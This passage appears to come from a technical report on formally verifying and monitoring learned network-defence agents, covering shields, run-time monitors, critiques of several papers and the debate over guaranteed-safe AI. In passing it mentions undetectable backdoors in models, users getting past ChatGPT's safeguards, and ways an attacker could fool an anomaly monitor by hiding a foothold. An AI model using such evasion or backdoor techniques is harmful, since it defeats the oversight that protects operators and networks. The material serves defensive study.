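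The other instructive case is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Under the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the American defence research agency DARPA hired professional hackers to attack it. In 2013 they gained enough control over the original version to crash it or send it anywhere they chose. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on seL4, a small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code that has been proved to stop programs from interfering with each other except through permitted channels. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight during which attackers struck through the camera software and an infected USB stick. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

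The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full control of the part that ran the camera. Nobody had proved the camera software correct. The engineers expected it to have weaknesses and relied on seL4 to contain them. A team could isolate a learned defender in the same way and let it reach the network only through a small verified program that forwards permitted commands. This would stop a compromised policy from sending forbidden commands to the network, though it could still choose badly among the permitted ones.

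The helicopter's guarantee also had limits. The seL4 proofs don't cover information that leaks through timing, and the argument from the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens both drones built this way and drones that rely on run-time monitoring alone.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, identify a deeper difference between the two fields. The correctness of conventional software depends on a machine its designers know, whereas an AI system acts in an environment its designers know only in part. The seL4 kernel can enforce isolation between programs itself, but whether a defender evicts an intruder also depends on what the intruder does.

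### How a shield works

The tool by Pranger and Könighofer computes a shield, which blocks or replaces risky actions at run time, from an environment model, a safety property and a limit on risk. For the single-host model and the property "no breach within ten steps", it would work as follows:

1. Compute the lowest probability of a breach within nine steps that any policy can achieve from each state. This is 0.072 from clean, 0.157 from foothold and 1 from breached.
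2. For each action in each state, average these numbers over the possible next states. Restoring a foothold leads to clean with probability 0.9 and to breached with probability 0.1, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.072 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.165. Monitoring a foothold has a risk of 0.5 × 0.157 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.578.
3. Allow the actions whose risk is within the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the shield allows the defender to restore a foothold but not to monitor it.
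4. At run time, look up the current state. The shield can either offer the policy only the allowed actions or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice.

A limit of 0.1 rules out both actions at a foothold. The tool then falls back on the less risky one, restoring, which has a risk of 0.165. A shield cannot enforce a requirement that no policy could meet.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. The calculation assumes that the defender acts as safely as possible after the current action, but a shielded policy may take another risky action at the next step. If the shield allows a shortcut that causes a breach 1% of the time, a policy that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one breach. To bound the total risk, a team has to verify the policy and the shield together. This also shows whether the shield's interventions break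 another requirement, such as keeping machines online.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their tool on two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, an agent had to cross slippery tiles to reach a goal without sliding into lava. With a shield and risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent soon earned high rewards and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the risk limit was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and stayed clear of the opponent, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end of training.

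A shield can slow a policy down. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) examined five policies for steering around obstacles. None had collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A shield prevented every collision in the tests by replacing between 5% and 11% of the actions, but it made the policies 31 to 40 times slower. To reduce the slowdown, Corsi and colleagues use a verifier to find input regions where the policy is safe and switch the shield on only outside them. A network defender that acts every five seconds may be able to tolerate a slow shield anyway.

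A shield needs to know the current state, which is the harder problem in security. In the grid worlds, the environment and its model come from the same description, so they match automatically. Elsewhere, the user has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If an attacker hides a foothold, this function returns "clean", the shield allows the defender to monitor, and the probability of a breach within ten steps can again reach 0.564.

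In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to infer the attacker's last action from what the defender sees. The inferences were highly accurate in a simulator, but the training used records of the attacker's true actions, which a defender on a real network does not have. A shield that relies on such an estimate is subject to errors in that estimate as well as in the environment model.

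### Watching the live system

A run-time monitor checks a formula against events as they happen. It needs only a stream of events that correspond to the labels in the formula, not an environment model. For example, G (alert → F≤2 handled) requires the defender to handle every alert within two steps. The monitor starts a countdown when an alert sounds and cancels it when the defender handles the alert.

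| Step | Event | Steps left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | No countdown | No violation so far |
| 2 | Alert | 2 | No violation so far |
| 3 | None | 1 | No violation so far |
| 4 | None | 0 | Violated |

The monitor can never confirm that the defender answers every alert by the deadline, because a later alert might go unanswered. Without the deadline, it could not detect a violation either, because the defender might still respond. For G ¬breached (the server is never breached), the monitor reports a violation only after the attacker is on the server, and only if a sensor detects the breach. A probability bound is harder to monitor because a single breach doesn't show that a 1% limit has been exceeded, so the monitor has to count outcomes over many intrusions.

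The team can get earlier warnings by also monitoring the assumptions behind the proof. It could measure how often restore commands fail or how late alerts arrive, and raise an alarm when either measurement leaves the range assumed in the model. This can also reveal that the network has changed since the proof.

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor that looks for unfamiliar situations in a 13-host network in the CybORG simulator. They ran their defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two scripted attackers, and recorded what the defender observed, what it did and what it observed next. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm when the latest combination of these three was too rare in the records.

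The definition of "too rare" made a large difference. These are the numbers of episodes, out of 1,000, with at least one alarm, although the attacker was the same as in training:

| Alarm when the recorded probability is | Exploring attacker | Attacker heading straight for the server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero (never seen) | 15 | 1 |
| Below 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| Below 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

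The monitor therefore flagged only combinations that had never occurred in training. When the exploring attacker switched to the direct strategy mid-episode, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine and changed to the policy trained against the new attacker. With this restore, each episode had at most two unfamiliar steps. Without the restore, the alarms continued even after the policy change. The monitor also detected a switch to a strategy for which the defender had no policy, but many more unfamiliar steps followed.

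These experiments all ran in a simulator, and Samaddar and colleagues warn that a real testbed may behave differently. Because the monitor detects unfamiliar behavior rather than danger, a new but harmless program could set off the alarm, and an attacker who works this out could provoke one restore after another. The monitor could also miss an attacker who hides a foothold. The defender would see a clean observation, choose to monitor, and see another clean observation. That combination is probably the most common one in the training records, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

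## Judging whether a verification result should raise trust

Someone who reads that a defender is "formally verified" needs more detail before relying on it. These are the questions to put to whoever produced the result:

| Ask for | A good answer | What a missing answer implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact formula | The formula, the meaning of every label, and the companion properties | The proof may cover a weaker requirement than the summary suggests |
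| The model and its evidence | The states, actions and rates, with the measurements behind them | The probability may describe an invented network |
| The threat model | A list of what the attacker can see, change and do | The result may cover only one scripted attacker, or none |
| The scope | "Closed-loop, 720 steps, from these starting states", or "single decisions, over these inputs" | Treat the result as step-wise |
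| The soundness of the method | A sound method with a known numerical error, ideally with a certificate that a second program can check | "Verified" may mean only that a search found no violation |
| The identity of the deployed weights | A hash, plus the number format, software and hardware | A different network may be running |
| Run-time checks | Monitors for the proof's assumptions, and a plan for when one fails | Nobody will notice when the proof stops applying |
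| Conditions that void the result | A list, such as retraining or new hosts, and an expiry date | People may go on citing the proof after it has lapsed |

A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a hash of the weights doesn't help if the threat model leaves out the attacker's main technique.

How much a proof should raise trust depends heavily on how likely its assumptions are to hold. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a breach within ten steps to 0.080, and a reviewer is 90% confident in the assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, the proof sets no limit, so the reviewer has to allow for a breach probability of 1. The overall limit is then 0.9 × 0.080 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.172. Retraining the defender until the proven probability falls to 0.01 would lower the overall limit to 0.109. Studying the network and its attackers until the reviewer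 is 99% confident would instead lower it to 0.089, without changing the defender.

### A verified defender for a power grid

An electricity grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Attackers can upset this balance, for example by switching large numbers of hijacked air conditioners on and off. Maiti and Dey trained a defender for *Smart Grid Security* that they describe as formally verified. It responds to attacks by disconnecting some of the load (customers' demand for power) or reducing generator output.

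Their proof covers observations with a frequency of at most 80 Hz, which they consider the worst an attack could cause on a grid that normally runs at 60 Hz. They state no lower limit, although some attacks push the frequency down. They also state no ranges for the other observations, such as the power flowing through each line. Another team could not reconstruct the input set from this description.

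Maiti and Dey trained the defender to keep the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, but the verifier found counterexamples for that range. They then narrowed the definition of unsafe to frequencies below 58 Hz or above 62 Hz, because those can damage customers' equipment, and the verifier found no counterexamples. They report this change openly, but the range now treated as safe includes conditions close to a blackout, since all generators shut down immediately at 61.8 Hz under the traditional protection rules they list.

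Maiti and Dey attribute the counterexamples to the agent's "stochastic nature", but they trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient, which produces a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation. The counterexamples were therefore faults in the network itself.

A more serious problem with the proof is that the network outputs commands, such as how much load to disconnect, while the unsafe set consists of frequencies. Predicting the frequency that results from a command requires a model of the grid, which the check didn't include. Maiti and Dey don't explain how they compared commands with frequencies, so their proof doesn't establish that the grid's frequency stays within any range.

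The check also covers only one decision at a time. In one simulated attack, the frequency took 3 seconds to reach the damaging range, which is about 300 decisions at the simulation's time step of 0.01 seconds.

The later tests did run in a closed loop. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real equipment to a simulation that runs in real time. Here the grid was still simulated, but a separate laptop ran the defender and exchanged observations and commands with the simulator over Ethernet. These are the results for the smallest of three standard test grids:

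| Attack | Extent | Defender's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked appliances | 30% of loads | Cut 10% of generation and 5% of load |
| False sensor readings | 40% of power-flow readings | Not listed |
| Scaled readings on the lines between areas | All of these readings | Cut 30% of load at 0.3 seconds and again at 0.6 seconds |
| Hijacked circuit breakers | 50% of breakers | Cut 25% of load at 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and 5% of generation at 1.7 seconds |

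In all four cases, the defender kept the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, while traditional protection let it reach the damaging range. When Maiti and Dey also introduced errors into the electrical properties of the lines in the largest grid, the frequency strayed by more than 0.5 Hz, but by less than the 2 Hz that can damage equipment.

These tests are better evidence about the grid than the proof because they include the grid's response to each command and use the network as converted for a graphics processor after the proof. But they cover only a few chosen scenarios, and Maiti and Dey give no count of repeated runs, so readers can't calculate a limit on the failure rate. A stable frequency also doesn't mean that customers have power, since cutting 30% of the load twice may protect equipment but leave many homes without electricity.

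The proof does not model an attacker. It covers a range of observations whether or not they are true, so it can't show that a command suits the real state of the grid when someone has falsified a reading. Maiti and Dey trained the defender against one type of attack at a time, and they warn that the defender may do worse against several at once. In their threat model, the attacker can access sensors, breakers and generator settings, but not the defender's computer or its connection to the grid.

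### A cyber-defence framework with formulas but no proof

Zhang and colleagues' Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF) learns from past logs which events cause which others, and uses the resulting causal graph to determine which steps an investigation may take. For example, the defender can't go from a first alert to a finished response without gathering evidence. One policy proposes responses, and a second policy, trained to avoid unjustified disruption, challenges them. If the two disagree strongly, a person decides.

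They express this last rule as an LTL formula, which amounts to:

G (uncertain → F escalated)

Here *uncertain* marks states where the policies disagree by more than a set threshold, and *escalated* marks states where the system has referred the decision to a person. A second formula, expressible in PCTL, requires escalation within T steps with probability at least 1 − η but leaves T and η unspecified.

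Zhang and colleagues did not run a model checker on either formula. They write that model checking "can be applied" to a finite version of their model, but say that they did not explore all its states or prove any LTL property.

Even a successful proof of the LTL formula could have missed a fault. In their pseudocode, the system chooses an action and may carry it out before comparing the disagreement with the threshold. Unless a separate safety rule intervenes, it could isolate a server first and ask a person afterwards, and the formula would still be true. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that strong disagreement suspends automatic action. A formula for that would be:

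G (uncertain → (¬disruptive U escalated))

where *disruptive* marks states in which the system is carrying out a disruptive action. Both formulas are vacuously true if the two policies never disagree, which could happen if an attacker hides the evidence from both.

The theorems that Zhang and colleagues do prove are much weaker than these formulas. The main one bounds the average number of steps that the framework wrongly allows because of an error in its causal graph. If the probability of such a mistake is at most ρ at each step, a run of T steps contains at most ρT of them on average. With ρ = 0.02 and 50 steps, the bound is an average of one per run. The arithmetic is correct, but ρ is assumed, and measuring it directly would require the true causal graph, which is unknown.

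Another theorem is that an extra check before disruptive actions can't increase the number of false alarms that lead to disruption. This is true of any such check, including one that blocks every response, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of missed attacks.

A third theorem shows that manipulating the logs can raise the rate of false alarms by at most d, the largest difference between any event's probability in ordinary logs and its probability in manipulated ones. The threat model limits how far the attacker can change each reading, but this doesn't limit d. Suppose a sensor always reports 5.00 and the attacker changes every reading to 5.01. The probability of a reading of 5.01 rises from 0 to 1, so d is 1, and the theorem allows any rate of false alarms.

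The threat model is the strongest part of C-MADF. It assumes that the attacker can control only part of the network and some of the monitoring channels, and can corrupt only a limited share of the historical data. It also assumes that at least one source of monitoring data remains trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues exclude an attacker who takes over the defence system or runs code inside it. None of the theorems applies once an attacker controls the machine that runs the defender, so a reviewer should ask how the organisation will protect that machine.

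Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from connected devices. C-MADF had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best of three other detectors, and it found 96.1% of the attacks. Because the traffic was recorded, no attacker could react to what the defender did, so the test supports a claim about detecting attacks but not about what happens after the defender isolates a machine.

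### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers also disagree about how much verification can achieve for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to M, φ and the model checker. The guarantee can be a proof that a failure never happens or an upper bound on its probability.

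They argue mainly that testing can't provide enough assurance when the stakes are high. Testers may overlook a failure that an adversary later finds, and someone can plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that satisfies its specification in the model for n steps also satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

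By this formula, if ε is 0.001, the guarantee for an hour of 720 steps is only about 49%. Raising it to 99% requires a model with an ε of about 0.000014. An attacker looks for situations in which the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in normal operation may be far lower than the rate under attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build a world model, but the assumptions in it can still be false.

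In 2016, Seshia and colleagues had already identified modelling environments and specifying learned systems as major obstacles. They treat these as research problems rather than reasons to give up. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which follows his later work in recommending that engineers divide the proof into smaller parts and combine it with run-time checks.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is much more sceptical, arguing that proofs apply to symbols and so can at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Perseverance's engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect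 software.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting conditions, or confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Both problems affect network defenders, because an attacker may already be inside the network when the defender starts, and a customer who uses a defender over the internet can't inspect its weights. Dickson's biological examples are less relevant, because a computer network is easier to model than a human body. In 2022, researchers could simulate a minimal cell for only 20 minutes, so a precise model of a body is a long way off. People built computer networks and can record much of what they do, although their users and attackers are hard to predict.

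A reply published with Dickson's essay accepts some of the criticism of the boldest proposals, but objects that Dickson treats narrower ones as if they were equally ambitious. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never harm anyone would require impossible simulations, but it is far easier to prove that it can't produce certain listed pathogens.

Supporters also argue that engineers can design systems to make proofs possible, and that a proof doesn't need to simulate every run. For example, an engineer can use conservation of energy to limit how high a pendulum could swing without calculating its path. Such proofs work best for properties of the designed system itself. A team might be able to prove that a defender sends only permitted commands, but not that a permitted restart will never trigger an unknown fault in an old database.

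Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for randomised software testing, values formal verification as one method among several but would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling.

The two kinds of work overlap, however, because building a useful M for security requires a threat model. The calculation can also show which threats matter most. In the single-host example, delaying alerts by one step does far more damage than doubling the foothold rate, which a list of threats would not have shown.

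A more modest proposal is to verify the infrastructure around an AI agent instead of the agent's choices. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank areas of work. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot eliminate all risks" and disclose that a team member co-founded a company that could benefit from some of the recommendations, including this one.

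One suggestion is a verified limit on how much data an agent can send out of a network. If the limit were 10 megabytes a day, stealing a 100-gigabyte database would take about 27 years, whatever the agent did. But the agent could still send out an encryption key of a few dozen bytes almost instantly.

Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to make verified software much cheaper to produce. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with modelling and specification any time soon. If proofs do become easy to produce, a larger share of the work will go into measuring the network and deciding what to require of the defender.

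### An argument that verification must be incomplete

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has high complexity.

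Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and a rule into a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output obeys the rule. The theorem is that a sound formal system T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. The proof is short:

1. Suppose T can prove such a statement for some large n.
2. Write a program that searches through all proofs in T until it finds one of this form, and then prints the x in it.
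3. The program has a fixed part and also has to contain the number n, which takes roughly log n bits. K(x) is therefore at most a constant plus a term that grows like log n.
4. For large n, this is smaller than n, so K(x) > n is false. But T is sound and can't prove a false statement, so the assumption in step 1 was wrong.

Gregory Chaitin published this argument for the statement "K(x) > n" in 1974, and Hasan adds P(x) to it.

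The theorem Hasan relies on rules out only proofs that a case is both compliant and above a certain complexity. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above that complexity therefore doesn't follow. A security team needs to know only that a case is compliant.

Suppose the rule is "if the alert bit is 1, the restore bit must also be 1", and the rest of the input is a million random bits of log data. A verifier can prove compliance in every compliant case by reading just those two bits, however complex the log is. Three of the four combinations of the two bits obey the rule, so the example also meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. The verifier can't prove that the log has no short description, but proving compliance doesn't require that.

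Verification has theoretical limits, such as the one Hosseini and colleagues proved for policies with memory. But a problem that no algorithm can solve in general may be easy in a particular case. The chain for the single-host defender has three states, and a ten-row table is enough to prove its ten-step bound. Hasan agrees that the limit concerns universal verification rather than individual cases.

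Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output. That can be useful, but the theorem doesn't support it, because Hasan's definitions let a verifier certify a case exactly when a proof of it exists in T. So if the verifier can't certify a case, there is no proof in T to attach.

### Proof as part of an assurance case

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence science laboratory (Dstl), shows where a proof could fit into an official assessment. It describes assurance as collecting evidence and arranging it in a logical argument, often called an assurance case. Some of the evidence is about how developers built the system, and some is about the finished product. A formal proof is evidence about the product, but the case still needs trials, validation and evidence about the development process.

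Dstl stresses that assurance "does not guarantee trustworthiness". It advises evaluators to look for evidence against the system, and suggests that those who find none probably haven't looked hard enough. For a verified defender, evaluators could ask skilled attackers to find an action that M leaves out. If the attackers find one, the team can add it to M and repeat the proof.

The amount of evidence required should depend on the risk, which grows with the number of systems and the time they are in use. A result that justifies a trial may therefore not justify a wide release. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a breach to 0.0001 per intrusion, and each network faces 100 intrusions a year. The expected number of breaches is at most 0.01 a year on one network, but could be as high as five a year across 500 networks.

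Dstl also recommends retesting after any change to the data, algorithm or hardware, and running most tests on the hardware the system will use in operation. By this standard, Maiti and Dey's hardware-in-the-loop tests were necessary after they converted their network, and a careful team would also have repeated the proof.

The people who assess a defender may lack the skills or information to check a proof. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with British officials and suppliers. One interviewee said that national security organisations generally do AI assurance well, while others described AI assurance in the armed forces as "nascent" or "not mature". The obstacles included a shortage of technical skills and the secrecy that makes it hard to share requirements and data with outside assessors. Assessors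 need to see both the network model and the list of attacker actions to judge what a proof covers.

One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers to provide evidence of meeting them, and the government to validate the system afterwards. For a verified defender, the buyer would then write φ and the threat model, making it harder for a supplier to choose a requirement that its product already meets.

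### Whether proofs change how operators behave

An assurance case helps an organisation decide whether to deploy a defender. The defender's operators then have to decide in each incident whether to let it act. A proof should make them rely on the defender more in the situations the proof covers, but not in others.

A team could test whether a proof makes operators overconfident by having two groups supervise the same defender in simulated incidents, with only one group seeing the proof and its conditions. The conditions would hold in some incidents and fail in others, for example because alerts arrive late. If the group with the proof trusted the defender more in both kinds of incident, the proof would have made them overconfident.

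Zhang and colleagues calibrated C-MADF's reliability score using the correctness of the recommended action, the consistency of the causal explanation and the stability of the output. They did not use operators' responses to the score, so it does not show whether a verification result should raise trust.

A permanent "verified" label could make people overconfident and discourage them from checking. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who have to approve many requests from AI agents may tire and start approving them without proper review. The study of programmers mentioned earlier found overconfidence in people who checked conditions on ordinary programs. This evidence is indirect, because neither source tested network operators who had seen a proof. A dashboard could show the label only while run-time monitors find that the measured assumptions hold, and show which assumption failed when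 the label disappears.
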